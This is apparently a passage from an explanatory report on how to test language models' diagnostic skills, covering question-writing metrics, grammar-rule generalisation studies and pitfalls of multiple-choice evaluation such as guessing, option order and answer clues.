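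An experiment that changed one step, held the others fixed and measured the effect on the gain would be more convincing still. Arora and colleagues came closest to this with the pronoun benchmark. GPT-J-6B scored 69.2% when they asked it directly what the pronoun referred to. When they had it first extract the phrase with the pronoun and turn that into a more precise question, it scored 74.7%, or about six more correct answers out of 104. This is some evidence that the extra steps help. But the extraction and the wording of the question changed together, and the team tested only one model, so the result can't show that models with better extraction scores benefit more.

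Swapping models between steps would get around both problems. GPT-J-6B could write the questions for T0 to answer, with the same passages and answering prompts as before. Another version could remove the solved examples and give T0 plain instructions instead. The two explanations for T0's small gain lead to different predictions:

| Change to T0's chain | If T0 writes poor questions | If T0 uses solved examples poorly |
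|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B writes the questions, T0 answers | Gain rises | Gain stays small |
| T0 does both, with instructions only | Gain stays small | Gain rises |

Both explanations could be partly right, in which case each change would help somewhat. Giving T0 questions written by a person would also show the most it could gain from better questions. The opposite test would put faulty questions into a chain that works well. If GPT-J-6B kept its full gain with questions about the wrong part of the statement, question generation could hardly be the reason for that gain.

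Researchers could test whether the ability to rewrite statements as questions makes the Ask Me Anything method work better. They could train a small model on this rewriting, and train an identical copy for the same length of time on something unrelated, such as translation. If the ability matters, the first model should improve on the question-generation tasks and gain more from the method than the copy does. Its gain on benchmarks that need no rewriting, such as BoolQ, should hardly change. If its diagnostic score rose but its gain from the method did not, the suite would have measured something that correlates with the method's success but doesn't cause it.

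## How can rewriting a statement as a question be tested?

The Ask Me Anything suite scores a model's questions by the words they share with one stored question. This works poorly because most statements can become several good questions, and a bad question can share nearly all its words with a good one. Other scoring methods come closer to human judgement. Researchers have also used question writing in controlled experiments to find out which grammar rule a model has learned.

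### What the rewriting requires

An English speaker turns a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "has" or "will") in front of the subject. "The train has left" becomes "Has the train left?" If the statement has no auxiliary, the speaker adds a form of "do", which carries the tense, and puts the main verb in its plain form. "The train left" becomes "Did the train leave?" A model that skips the last step produces "Did the train left?"

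Questions with "who", "what" or a similar word also require a choice of what to ask about. "The cook dropped a plate" can become "Who dropped a plate?", where the question word replaces the subject, or "What did the cook drop?", which also needs a form of "do". The choice matters in the Ask Me Anything method because each question checks a different part of the claim.

The suite has a task for each of three variants, and Arora and colleagues published one item from each:

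| Variant | Statement | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | The father and son went camping to California. | Did the father and son go camping? |
| "Who", "what" and so on | Aristide kills Prime Minister Robert Malval | Who killed Prime Minister Robert Malval? |
| Placeholder | Most of the light comes from the placeholder | Where does most of the light come from? |

In the last task, the word "placeholder" stands for something missing from the statement, and the model has to write a question about it. The placeholder shows which part to ask about, but the model still has to infer whether the missing thing is a person, a place or an object.

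Two of these references depart from their statements. The camping question leaves out California, and the question about Malval changes "kills" to "killed". The Malval instruction also specifies only "a question", not which kind, so "Whom does Aristide kill?" and "Does Aristide kill Prime Minister Robert Malval?" both comply with it.

### Scoring by shared words

ROUGE-1 compares single words. If the output has *a* words, the reference has *b* words and they share *m*, the F1 version of the score is

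ROUGE-1 = 2m / (a + b)

This combines precision (m/a) and recall (m/b) as token F1 does. ROUGE-L uses the same formula, but *m* is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Without capitals and punctuation, the camping reference has seven words. "Did the father and son go camping to California?" has nine, including all seven from the reference, so it scores 14/16, or 0.875. "Did the father and son not go camping?" has eight words and also includes all seven, so it scores 14/15, or 0.933. The table adds some other possible outputs:

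| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Good question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the father and son go camping to California? | 0.875 | 0.875 | Yes |
| Did the son and father go camping? | 1.000 | 0.714 | Yes |
| Did the father and son not go camping? | 0.933 | 0.933 | No, negated |
| Did the father and son went camping? | 0.857 | 0.857 | No, wrong verb form |
| The father and son did go camping. | 1.000 | 0.857 | No, a statement |
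| The father and son went camping to California. | 0.667 | 0.667 | No, unchanged |

The most faithful question scores lower than the negated one because it keeps a detail that the reference dropped. ROUGE-L penalizes "The father and son did go camping" because its word order is wrong for a question, but it penalizes the harmless swap of "father" and "son" twice as much. Recall alone would not help, since the faithful question and the negated one would both score 1.

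The scoring errors are larger for the Malval item. "Whom does Aristide kill?" is a valid question, but it shares no word with the reference and scores 0. Some versions of ROUGE reduce words to their stems, so that "kill" matches "killed", which raises the score to 0.2. "Who does Prime Minister Robert Malval kill?" makes the victim the killer, yet it scores 0.769 without stemming.

A program that copied each statement unchanged would score 0.667 on the camping and Malval items and 0.625 on the placeholder item. An average of about 0.65 on items like these could therefore come from a model that never produces a question. Test builders can detect such a model by reporting the score for copying next to the model's score, but negated questions could still outscore faithful ones.

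### People as judges: the Turking Test

Efrat and Levy (2020), in *The Turking Test*, avoided word matching by having people judge the outputs. They gave GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, the instructions that paid workers had followed to write items for well-known datasets. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model had to read a Wikipedia paragraph and write questions that a phrase from it could answer. For NewsQA, it read the highlights of a news story and wrote questions about the story. These tasks are harder than rewriting one statement because the model also has to find something worth asking.

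The judges marked leniently. They accepted a SQuAD output if it had three acceptable questions, even without answers, and they ignored any introduction before the questions and any irrelevant text after them. They still accepted only 1 of 500 SQuAD outputs (0.2%) and 21 of 500 NewsQA outputs (4.2%).

Efrat and Levy suggest that NewsQA was easier than SQuAD because a question only had to be sensible and on topic, whereas SQuAD required the answer to be in the paragraph. The gap may also come from the instructions, since only the NewsQA prompt included a solved example. But the prompt for a third task, writing sentences that a photo caption supports or contradicts, included one too, and GPT-2 succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts there.

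They also measured form consistency, which is whether an output would be correct for some other input of the same kind. For example, if the paragraph is about a silver collection and the model writes three clear questions about Napoleon's childhood, the output is wrong but form consistent, because a paragraph about Napoleon could answer all three. In samples of 50 outputs each, only 6% of the SQuAD outputs and 22% of the NewsQA outputs were form consistent. Most of the failures were therefore more basic than asking about the wrong thing.

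In the error analysis, GPT-2 continued the list of highlights in 24% of NewsQA outputs, as a base model might be expected to do. In 49% of the outputs, it wrote a "why" question or a kind of "how" question that the instructions ruled out. In 38% of SQuAD outputs, every question was either unrelated to the paragraph or general enough to fit any paragraph, such as whether the passage was well organised. The very low success rates therefore measure how well GPT-2 follows long instructions as much as how well it writes questions.

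The judges agreed with each other on 98% of a sample of outputs, but they rejected nearly everything. If they accepted 1.6% of the sample, the average acceptance rate across the three tasks, Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.36.

### Better automatic scorers

A builder who wants to keep ROUGE can store several references for each item and use the highest score. Adding "Did the father and son go camping to California?" as a second reference would give the faithful question a perfect score. The negated question would still score 0.933 because it resembles the original reference. Extra references therefore reduce the number of good questions that score too low without lowering the scores of bad ones.

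Exact-match scoring becomes practical if a program generates the statements from a small grammar, because the same grammar can produce the one correct yes/no question for each statement. The scorer then rejects negated questions, wrong verb forms and copied statements. This method suits yes/no questions best, since a statement has a single correct "who" or "what" question only if the instruction specifies which part to ask about.

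Another approach is to check whether the original statement answers the question. A second model reads "Aristide kills Prime Minister Robert Malval" and answers "Whom does Aristide kill?" Its answer should be the part the question left out, here Malval. "Whom does Malval kill?" fails because the statement doesn't answer it. But "Who is Prime Minister?" would pass unless the scorer also required the question and its answer to contain all the information in the statement.

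Yes/no questions need a different check, because "Did anyone go camping?" has the right answer, "yes", but omits most of the statement's content. The builder could pair the statement with altered versions, such as one in which a father and daughter went camping and one in which the father and son stayed at home. The answer to a good question should be "yes" for the original statement and something else for each altered version.

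Recent studies support parts of this approach. In *Generate-Then-Validate* (2025), seven experts and two language models answered multiple-choice questions that a small model had helped to write. The average kappa was 0.70 between experts and 0.76 between each model and the experts. A model can therefore replace a person in answering clear questions, at least multiple-choice ones. Models also seem able to judge whether an answer is correct. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model judge agreed with a human annotator on 98% of answers to questions with a single correct answer. Neither study tested questions made from single statements, and a scorer that used a model for both answering and judging would accumulate errors from both steps.

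The builder can also ask a model to judge the question directly. *QGEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists seven qualities to judge: fluency, clarity, conciseness, relevance, consistency with the source, whether the question has an answer, and whether that answer is the intended one. Most of the question-writing systems tested did poorly on the last two, and a reader could miss these failures if the question sounded natural. Existing automatic metrics did not consistently match human judgements across the seven qualities. Scoring each quality separately would distinguish a model that writes bad English from one that writes good English but asks the wrong question.

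In *MIRROR* (2024), GPT-4 and Gemini judged questions by scoring them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as grammar and relevance. Their scores correlated more strongly with human scores when the models first received a list of the question's strengths and flaws than when they scored the question directly.

The choice of judge also matters. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 model judges with people, though not specifically on generated questions. The human markers' average kappa with each other was 0.80, and 27 of the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two smaller judges, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, did much worse on 300 responses from a version of GPT-2. Both gave nearly the same scores each time they judged a response, but the scores were too generous and their correlations with human ratings were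 only 0.34 and 0.28 respectively, so checking that a judge is consistent can't replace comparing its scores with human ratings.

For a suite as small as Ask Me Anything, people could mark every question by hand. Its three question-writing tasks have 150 items in total, so ten models would produce 1,500 questions. At ten seconds each, one person could mark them in a little over four hours.

### Which rule did the model learn?

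Even perfect scoring doesn't reveal how a model arrived at its questions. For example, GPT-J-6B failed on a prompt with three solved placeholder examples. In two of them the placeholder was the subject, so replacing the subject with "who" or "what" gave the right question. In the new statement, a man named Rossello warned that an island could feel the placeholder's wrath around noon on Wednesday. The model should have asked whose wrath it was, but it replaced "Rossello" with "Who" and copied the rest, including the placeholder. It may have learned to replace the subject, but a single failure is weak evidence for any particular rule.

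McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, designed an experiment that could separate two such rules. They trained small neural networks from scratch on sentences from a grammar with 75 words. A marker at the end of each sentence told the network whether to copy the sentence or turn it into a yes/no question. Every question in the training set fitted both of these rules:

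- Move the main verb's auxiliary to the front.
- Move the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front.

The two rules produce different questions when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary, as in "The dogs that don't bark do bite". The main-verb rule gives "Do the dogs that don't bark bite?" and the first-auxiliary rule gives "Don't the dogs that bark do bite?" During training, the networks only copied sentences of this kind, but in the test they had to turn them into questions. Linguists have long been interested in this case because children learn the main-verb rule, although they may rarely hear a sentence that rules out the other one.

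Most networks made unrelated mistakes on the new questions, such as stopping early or confusing similar words, so almost none of their outputs matched the correct question exactly. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word, which is enough to tell the rules apart because every test sentence had two different auxiliaries. The table shows the median over 100 training runs for some of the designs. GRUs and LSTMs read a sentence one word at a time, and attention lets them look back at earlier words.

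| Network | First word fits the main-verb rule |
|---|---|
| GRU without attention | 1% |
| GRU with attention based on position | 78% |
| GRU with attention based on content | 17% |
| LSTM with attention based on position | 5% |
| Tree-shaped GRU, given each sentence's grammatical structure | 99% |

The GRU that scored 78% may not have learned to use grammatical structure. When the team trained the same design to change past-tense verbs to the present, it made each verb agree with the nearest noun instead of the subject and scored 0% on the test sentences. The tree-shaped network scored 94% on that task. It was also the only network that often wrote the whole question correctly, in 69% of cases. When the team gave it incorrect structures, its first-word score on questions fell to 5%.

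The original test measured which rule a network learned when the training examples fitted both, so the low scores did not mean that the other networks were unable to learn the main-verb rule. When McCoy and colleagues added training examples that fitted only one rule, an ordinary GRU learned whichever rule those examples supported and got every first word right. The rule a network learned from the original examples could also depend on chance, since one design scored anywhere from 17% to 90% depending on its random starting values and the order of the training examples.

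Later work repeated the experiment with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, trained small ones with about 200,000 parameters and measured the probability that each gave to the outputs of the two rules:

| Transformer | First word: main-verb rule | First word: first-auxiliary rule | Whole question: main-verb rule | Whole question: first-auxiliary rule |
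|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.5% | 35.5% | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| With a stack | 73.2% | 26.8% | 31.8% | 1.8% |

A stack is a form of memory that can help a network keep track of unfinished phrases. For the ordinary transformer, scoring only the first word suggests that it followed the main-verb rule more often, while scoring the whole question suggests the opposite. Most of its outputs didn't completely fit either rule, which a suite that scored only first words would have missed.

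A network that has not learned the task at all can also get a misleadingly high first-word score. An LSTM in the same study assigned only 0.3% probability to the correct output on ordinary test items, yet its first-word score for the main-verb rule was 49.7%. DuSell and Cotterell's main comparison therefore includes only networks that scored at least 90% on the ordinary test.

Training on large amounts of text makes a model more likely to follow the main-verb rule. DuSell and Cotterell collected earlier results for a similar version of the task, in which four models trained this way chose the right first word 59% to 99% of the time. Continuing to train small transformers long after they had mastered the ordinary items also helped, with first-word scores of 75% to 92% in three studies.

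### From solved examples to current models

Large language models can attempt the same test without further training. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave models up to eight solved examples in a prompt, all fitting both rules, then tested them on sentences for which the rules gave different answers. GPT-4 chose the right first word 97% of the time when the examples included a breakdown of each sentence as Python code, and 96% when nonsense words replaced informative names in the code, such as "main_subject". The same change lowered the score of code-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model trained on code, from 97% to 76%, so it seems to have relied on the names.

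Size alone did not explain the differences between models. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters and extra training on code, was better at forming questions than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. GPT-3 and an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo did not master even sentences that resembled the solved examples. Zero-shot prompts also worked badly, with models often dropping auxiliaries or producing a label such as "True" instead of a question.

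The models tended to move whichever auxiliary was positive, choosing "has" over "hasn't" regardless of which belonged to the main verb. Most of their errors fit this pattern, which the test was not designed to detect. Half the verbs in the solved examples were negative, so the examples did not teach the habit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it comes from ordinary text, where positive forms are more common, especially at the start of a question.

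A model that always moves the positive auxiliary can easily appear partly successful. Suppose each test sentence has one positive and one negative auxiliary, and the main auxiliary is positive in half of the sentences. The model will score 50%, the same as one that picks at random. Scoring the two halves separately would distinguish them, because the first model would score 100% on one half and 0% on the other, while the second would score about 50% on both.

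By 2025, some models could recognize correct word order in questions as well as produce it. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked models including GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 to rate the acceptability of sentences, and they reliably distinguished correct from incorrect placement of the auxiliary verb. This makes such models plausible judges of grammar in a question-writing task, though not of whether a question keeps the statement's meaning.

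More recently, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested GPT-OSS, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave it at least one solved example and asked it to turn generated sentences into yes/no questions. The subjects and objects could contain adjectives, prepositional phrases and relative clauses. One sentence was about a professor "who the painter will encourage" and who "would visit" a musician, so the model had to move "would" and leave "will" in place. It answered more than 96% of the items correctly. A model that always moved the first auxiliary could not reach this score unless such sentences were very rare.

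McCoy and colleagues also replaced the model's internal representations of the input with vectors from a formula that pairs words with their places in the sentence, and found that these vectors could largely reproduce the model's behaviour. This is evidence, which a score alone cannot provide, that the model uses information about how the words are arranged.

GPT-OSS is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so yes/no questions from short generated sentences probably no longer distinguish between leading models. Harder items could use long news sentences with the placeholder deep inside a clause, as in the Rossello example. They could also specify which part of the sentence to ask about, so that the scorer can tell a badly formed question from a good question about something else.

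## What does choosing from given options measure?

A statement can be turned into many good questions, but a list of options usually contains only one right answer, so answer selection should be easier to score than question generation. The Ask Me Anything suite, however, only checks that the model's answer is on the list, not that it is right. Checking for the right answer would be simple, but the percentage correct would also depend on lucky guesses, the order of the options, clues in their wording and how the tester reads the model's answer.

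### A rule that accepts every option

In the published item for choosing a category, the model is given the 14 categories of DBPedia and must choose the one that fits a "journal". The reference answer is "written work", but Arora and colleagues count any listed candidate as correct, so "album" and "village" also score 1. A program that picked a category at random would score 100%, though it would find the right one only one time in 14 (7%). The answer "periodical" would score 0, although it shows a better grasp of the word than "village" does.

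In the published item for the other selection task, a passage describes Microsoft as a producer of software, consumer electronics and personal computers. The model has to choose what the company sells, and the options are consumer electronics, "Play Stations" and cameras. All three answers score 1.

Both tasks therefore measure whether an answer has a valid form, which the prompting method did need. For GPT-J-6B, the step that turned summaries such as "journal" into permitted categories enabled gains over the few-shot baseline of 33.3% on DBPedia and 11.1% on AGNews, a benchmark with four news topics. But this step can only raise accuracy if the model usually turns "journal" into the right category, which the diagnostic score doesn't measure.

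The builder of a task suite can easily report both the share of answers that are on the list of options and the share that are correct. If 45 of a model's 50 answers are on the list and 30 are correct, it scores 90% for valid form and 60% for correct choice. The model loses 10 points for answers that are not on the list and 30 for wrong choices from it, and these errors need different fixes.

### Three ways to read a choice

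Testers can read a model's choice in three ways:

1. They let the model write an answer and look for the option in the text.
2. They compare the probabilities of the option letters as the next token.
3. They compare the probabilities of the option texts, given only the question.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) gives formulas for the last two. The score of a letter is its log-probability after the question and the full list. The score of an option text is the average log-probability of its tokens:

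score = (1/T) × Σ log P(xₜ | question, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. Averaging keeps long options from losing just because they have more tokens. Suppose "film" is one token with a probability of 0.02, while "written" has a probability of 0.05 and "work" has a probability of 0.3 after "written". "Written work" then has a total probability of 0.015, so "film" wins on total probability. "Written work" wins on the average natural logarithm, which is −2.10 for "written work" and −3.91 for "film".

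The Ask Me Anything rule tests whether an answer has a valid form, which only makes sense for text the model has written. Comparing probabilities always yields an option from the list, so every model would score 100% under this rule.

The methods can disagree about the same model. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) gave MMLU questions to six instruction-tuned models and compared the most probable letter with the choice in the written answer. The two differed on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and 51.4% for Llama 2 7B, which scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on its letters. A chat model may start with a word such as "Sure", and the letter probabilities at that point poorly predict the answer that follows. It may also refuse to answer, whereas comparing letter probabilities always produces a choice. Llama 2 7B refused every question on moral scenarios, so it got none of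 them right when scored on its text.

*A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) tested small open models, including GPT-J-6B, and found that 17 of them (65%) chose mostly or only "A" when their answers were read from letter probabilities. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) found that comparing option texts worked best for GPT-3, while choosing a letter worked best for Codex and Instruct, two OpenAI models with further training. A gap between a base model and an instruction-tuned one may therefore come partly from how the tester reads their answers.

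Written answers seem safer to use than letter probabilities for instruction-tuned models. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that they changed less when the prompt was altered. *BenchMarker* (2026) tests ten models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and Cohere families and has them give their choice in a structured reply.

### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option items right by guessing. To remove these lucky guesses, suppose a model knows the answer to a share *c* of the items and picks at random on the rest. With *k* options, its accuracy is p = c + (1 − c)/k. Solving for *c* gives

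c = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Corrected for guessing, an accuracy of 40% on four options becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%. Accuracies of 60% on two options, 28% on ten and about 26% on fourteen also give a corrected score of 20%, so raw accuracies on lists of different lengths are not comparable. The formula is the same as Cohen's kappa with chance agreement set to 1/k, where k is the number of options.

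An examiner can get the same result by subtracting 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong answer. With 40% right and 60% wrong on four options, this gives 0.40 − 0.60/3 = 0.20. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) suggest penalizing wrong answers and letting the model leave questions blank. This rewards a model for skipping questions it would otherwise get wrong.

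The correction assumes that a model either can work out the answer or can't rule out any of the options. A model that always ruled out two of four wrong options and guessed between the other two would average 50%, or 33% after correction, without ever working out an answer fully. The formula also assumes that guesses are random. If a model always answers "A" and A is correct for 29% of the questions, its corrected score is about 5%, even though its answers don't depend on the questions.

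### Does the order of the options matter?

The order of the options had a large effect on older models' accuracy. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied 20 models and measured how accuracy changed when every right answer was moved to the same position. On MMLU, LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% in the original order, 68.2% with every right answer at A and 41.2% with every right answer at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.2% in the original order, 74.2% with every right answer at C and 60.9% with every right answer at D. With every right answer at A, LLaMA-30B scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, by 68.2% to 65.3%.

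The team also tested whether models preferred certain letters or certain positions. They measured bias by how much accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that C might label the first option, reduced it only to 5.1, but removing the letters and asking for the option's text reduced it to 1.0. They concluded that a preference for certain letters was a main cause of the bias, although some other models stayed clearly biased without letters.

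Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more recent model, seems to choose options in some positions more often than in others. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed it the options of legal exam questions without the questions. It chose the first option 9.2% of the time when the options were labeled with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with numbers.

A single figure for bias can hide an important difference between models. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked each question once for every rotation of its options (ABCD, DABC and so on). A model that sticks to one option will give each letter once. A model that answers "A" every time will choose a different option each time, which counts as a flip. They proved that

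unevenness of the chosen letters = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes. The unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, and the skew is the same measure calculated only on the flipped questions. An unevenness of 0.04 could mean that a model flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.1, or on 10% with a skew of 0.4. The first model is often uncertain and slightly biased towards some letters, while the second is rarely uncertain but strongly biased towards one letter.

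Across 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. This is partly arithmetic, because a model gets every flipped question wrong at least once. A model with 95% accuracy on four options can therefore flip on at most 20% of questions. But the pattern also held where this limit had no effect.

Ok and colleagues also compared two remedies. Dividing out a model's general preference for each letter removed almost none of the flips. Combining the probabilities from one order with those from its reverse removed about a third of them, but partly because the model then chose the same wrong option every time.

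Shuffling the options now changes few of the strongest models' answers on questions they can solve. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 98.8% to 98.7%. Frontier models changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of their answers, and small models changed 25% to 30%. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test of four models in which position bias was detectable only at accuracies of roughly 60% to 95%. Above that range, the models made too few mistakes for a bias to show.

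The order of the options can still affect a model's choice when no option is clearly right. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) presents scenarios about escalation and arms control, with the options in random order. On one set of two-option questions, the GPT model chose the second option 61.8% of the time, Claude 54.7% and Gemini 49.9%. On another set, all three split their choices almost evenly.

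A small suite can control for option order by trying every rotation, which takes only 700 prompts for 50 items with 14 options each. This would be worthwhile for the Ask Me Anything task, because "written work" is last on the published list and a model that tends to choose the last option would get that item right.

### Can a model answer without the question?

Rotating the options does not remove clues in their wording. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) deleted the questions from three benchmarks and gave four open models only the options, after some solved examples in the same form. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may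 have revealed the answers.

The team also checked whether the models had memorised the answers. They kept the question but put the right answer beside all four letters, so that only a model that had memorised the item could reliably pick the correct letter. The models did little or no better than the baseline, so exact memorisation probably doesn't explain the result.

Training can show how many clues the options contain. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to pick the right option without seeing the question. Correcting for chance makes its scores comparable:

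| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy without the question | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options and make guessing harder, but the options also became easier to tell apart. The scores of a model specially trained to answer from the options alone show that they contain clues, but don't show that ordinary models use them. Without that training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro's options alone. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) used 820 questions chosen to expose reliance on such clues, and found no sign of it in 12 models that could see both the question and the options.

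Answering correctly without the question may also involve real knowledge. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on the options alone, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The team also read samples of written reasoning from three of the models, which often included a guess at the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when it led to the right answer, compared with 9% when the answer was wrong.

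Other successes came from shortcuts. One hidden question was about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, but because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the team replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

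Ovcharov's study, the most thorough test on recent models, uses 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include performing "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code would recognise the first as legal language without reading the question.

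Ovcharov tried to remove such items by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 the options in eight random orders and dropping every item it got right at least five times. Without the question, Haiku then scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Filtering with one model therefore does not prevent a stronger model from answering many of the remaining items without the question.

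A model can appear to succeed in this way by favouring one position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% by answering "A" on 92% of the items. Ovcharov put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn to separate position preference from use of the options' content. If a model ignores the content, its accuracy at each position equals how often it chooses that position, so the four accuracies add up to 1. They added up to 1.43 for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.01 for GPT-5.6, so both models were using the content.

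Seeing the questions still helped, since GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% with them on a sample of the same items. Scores without the questions also depend on how the options are worded. On LEXam, another set of law exam questions, these scores were at chance because options such as "i and iii" only refer to statements in the question.

The category task in the Ask Me Anything suite is mostly safe from this problem. Its options are always the same, so without the word "journal" a model could only guess from how often each category occurs. The Microsoft item is more vulnerable, because a model may know what the company sells without reading the passage. Rerunning the items without the passages would show how often this happens.

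### Why is selecting harder than labelling?

A selection task can involve choosing one option for each text or choosing texts from a list. For example, a model could read a numbered list of film reviews and give the numbers of the positive ones. This requires the same judgements as labelling every review, but Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025), in *Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation*, found that seven models were much worse at it than at labelling across six classification datasets.

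An earlier version of the paper, *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once* (2024), reports that the models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, labelled 75.5% of texts correctly one by one and 72.3% in batches, so the length of the lists alone was not the problem. Accuracy was 12.1 points lower than for batches when one prompt asked the models to list the numbers of the texts that belonged under every label, and 32.0 points lower when each label had its own prompt.

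The team then replaced each text in one dataset with its correct label, so the models only had to select. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B got nearly everything right. They could label texts and select numbers separately but did badly when they had to do both at once, which tests of each operation alone would not have shown.

The scoring may account for part of the 32-point drop. A text counts as correct only if the model puts its number under the right label and under no other. If two labels have separate prompts and the model is right 85% of the time on each, it will get both right for only 72% of texts, assuming its mistakes are independent. The scoring explains less of the 12.1-point drop, because a model that handles all the labels in one reply can base later assignments on earlier ones.

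These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and repeating the test on current ones would take little effort. Questions with several right options can still be difficult. In *MMDM* (2026), a decision-making benchmark, the best score on 523 such questions was 36.9%. However, many of these questions involve checking plans or choices that depend on each other, so the low score may have little to do with selecting options.

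### Free answers instead of options

Testers can avoid clues in the options by leaving the options out. In answer matching, the model answers freely and a model judge compares the answer with the reference. Chandak and colleagues compared this with other methods by testing Qwen2.5-7B on hard mathematics problems, where a program could check the free answers reliably. They measured each method's agreement with that program using Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does.

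| Method | Agreement with the checking program |
|---|---|
| Free answer, matched to the reference by a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |
| Free answer, judged by DeepSeek V3 without the reference | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option text | 0.07 |

In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice and free answers disagreed, the model chose the right option but gave a wrong free answer. Multiple choice is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can produce an answer, though it may still be a good measure of whether it can recognise one.

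The difference also affects how models rank. Without the answer options in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, several models changed places, accuracy fell by more than 20%, and the best of the models tested in 2025 scored 60%. Answer matching cost no more to run than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they had options to consider.

It doesn't suit every question, however, because many multiple-choice questions make sense only with their options and others have several right answers. Removing both kinds cut the datasets by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving vague answers or several answers at once.

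Neither of the published Ask Me Anything items would pass this filter. The journal item depends on its list, because without it "periodical" is a good answer to what kind of thing a journal is, but it doesn't mean the same as "written work". The Microsoft passage supports at least three answers to what the company sells, so a builder would have to rewrite that item or store several reference answers.

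### When the real task has a fixed list

Options make scoring easy because, once the tester has read the model's choice, they don't have to judge whether it means the same as the reference. Balepur and colleagues estimate that only about 7% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something, so multiple choice does not represent general use well. They still recommend it for testing comprehension and for tasks that consist of comparing given answers, such as ranking search results.

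Sorting messages into fixed categories is another such job. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) tested this on 600 short user requests, each with one correct intent from a list of up to 150. One commercial model's accuracy fell from 99.0% with 5 options to 91.3% with 150. Guessing explains almost none of this drop, since correcting for it gives 98.8% and 91.2%. The accuracy of a smaller model, Kev-9B, fell from 98.0% to 85.0%.

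A third model fell from 85.2% with 20 options to 2.0% with 50, because its limit on input length had reduced every option to a short key without its description. Splitting the choice into two steps, first a broad subject and then the intent, did not help the commercial model either. Its accuracy was 67.3%, because it chose the right subject only 70.3% of the time. A test with five options would not have revealed either problem, so the list in a diagnostic task should be as long as the one the model will get in use.

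## How can span extraction be tested?

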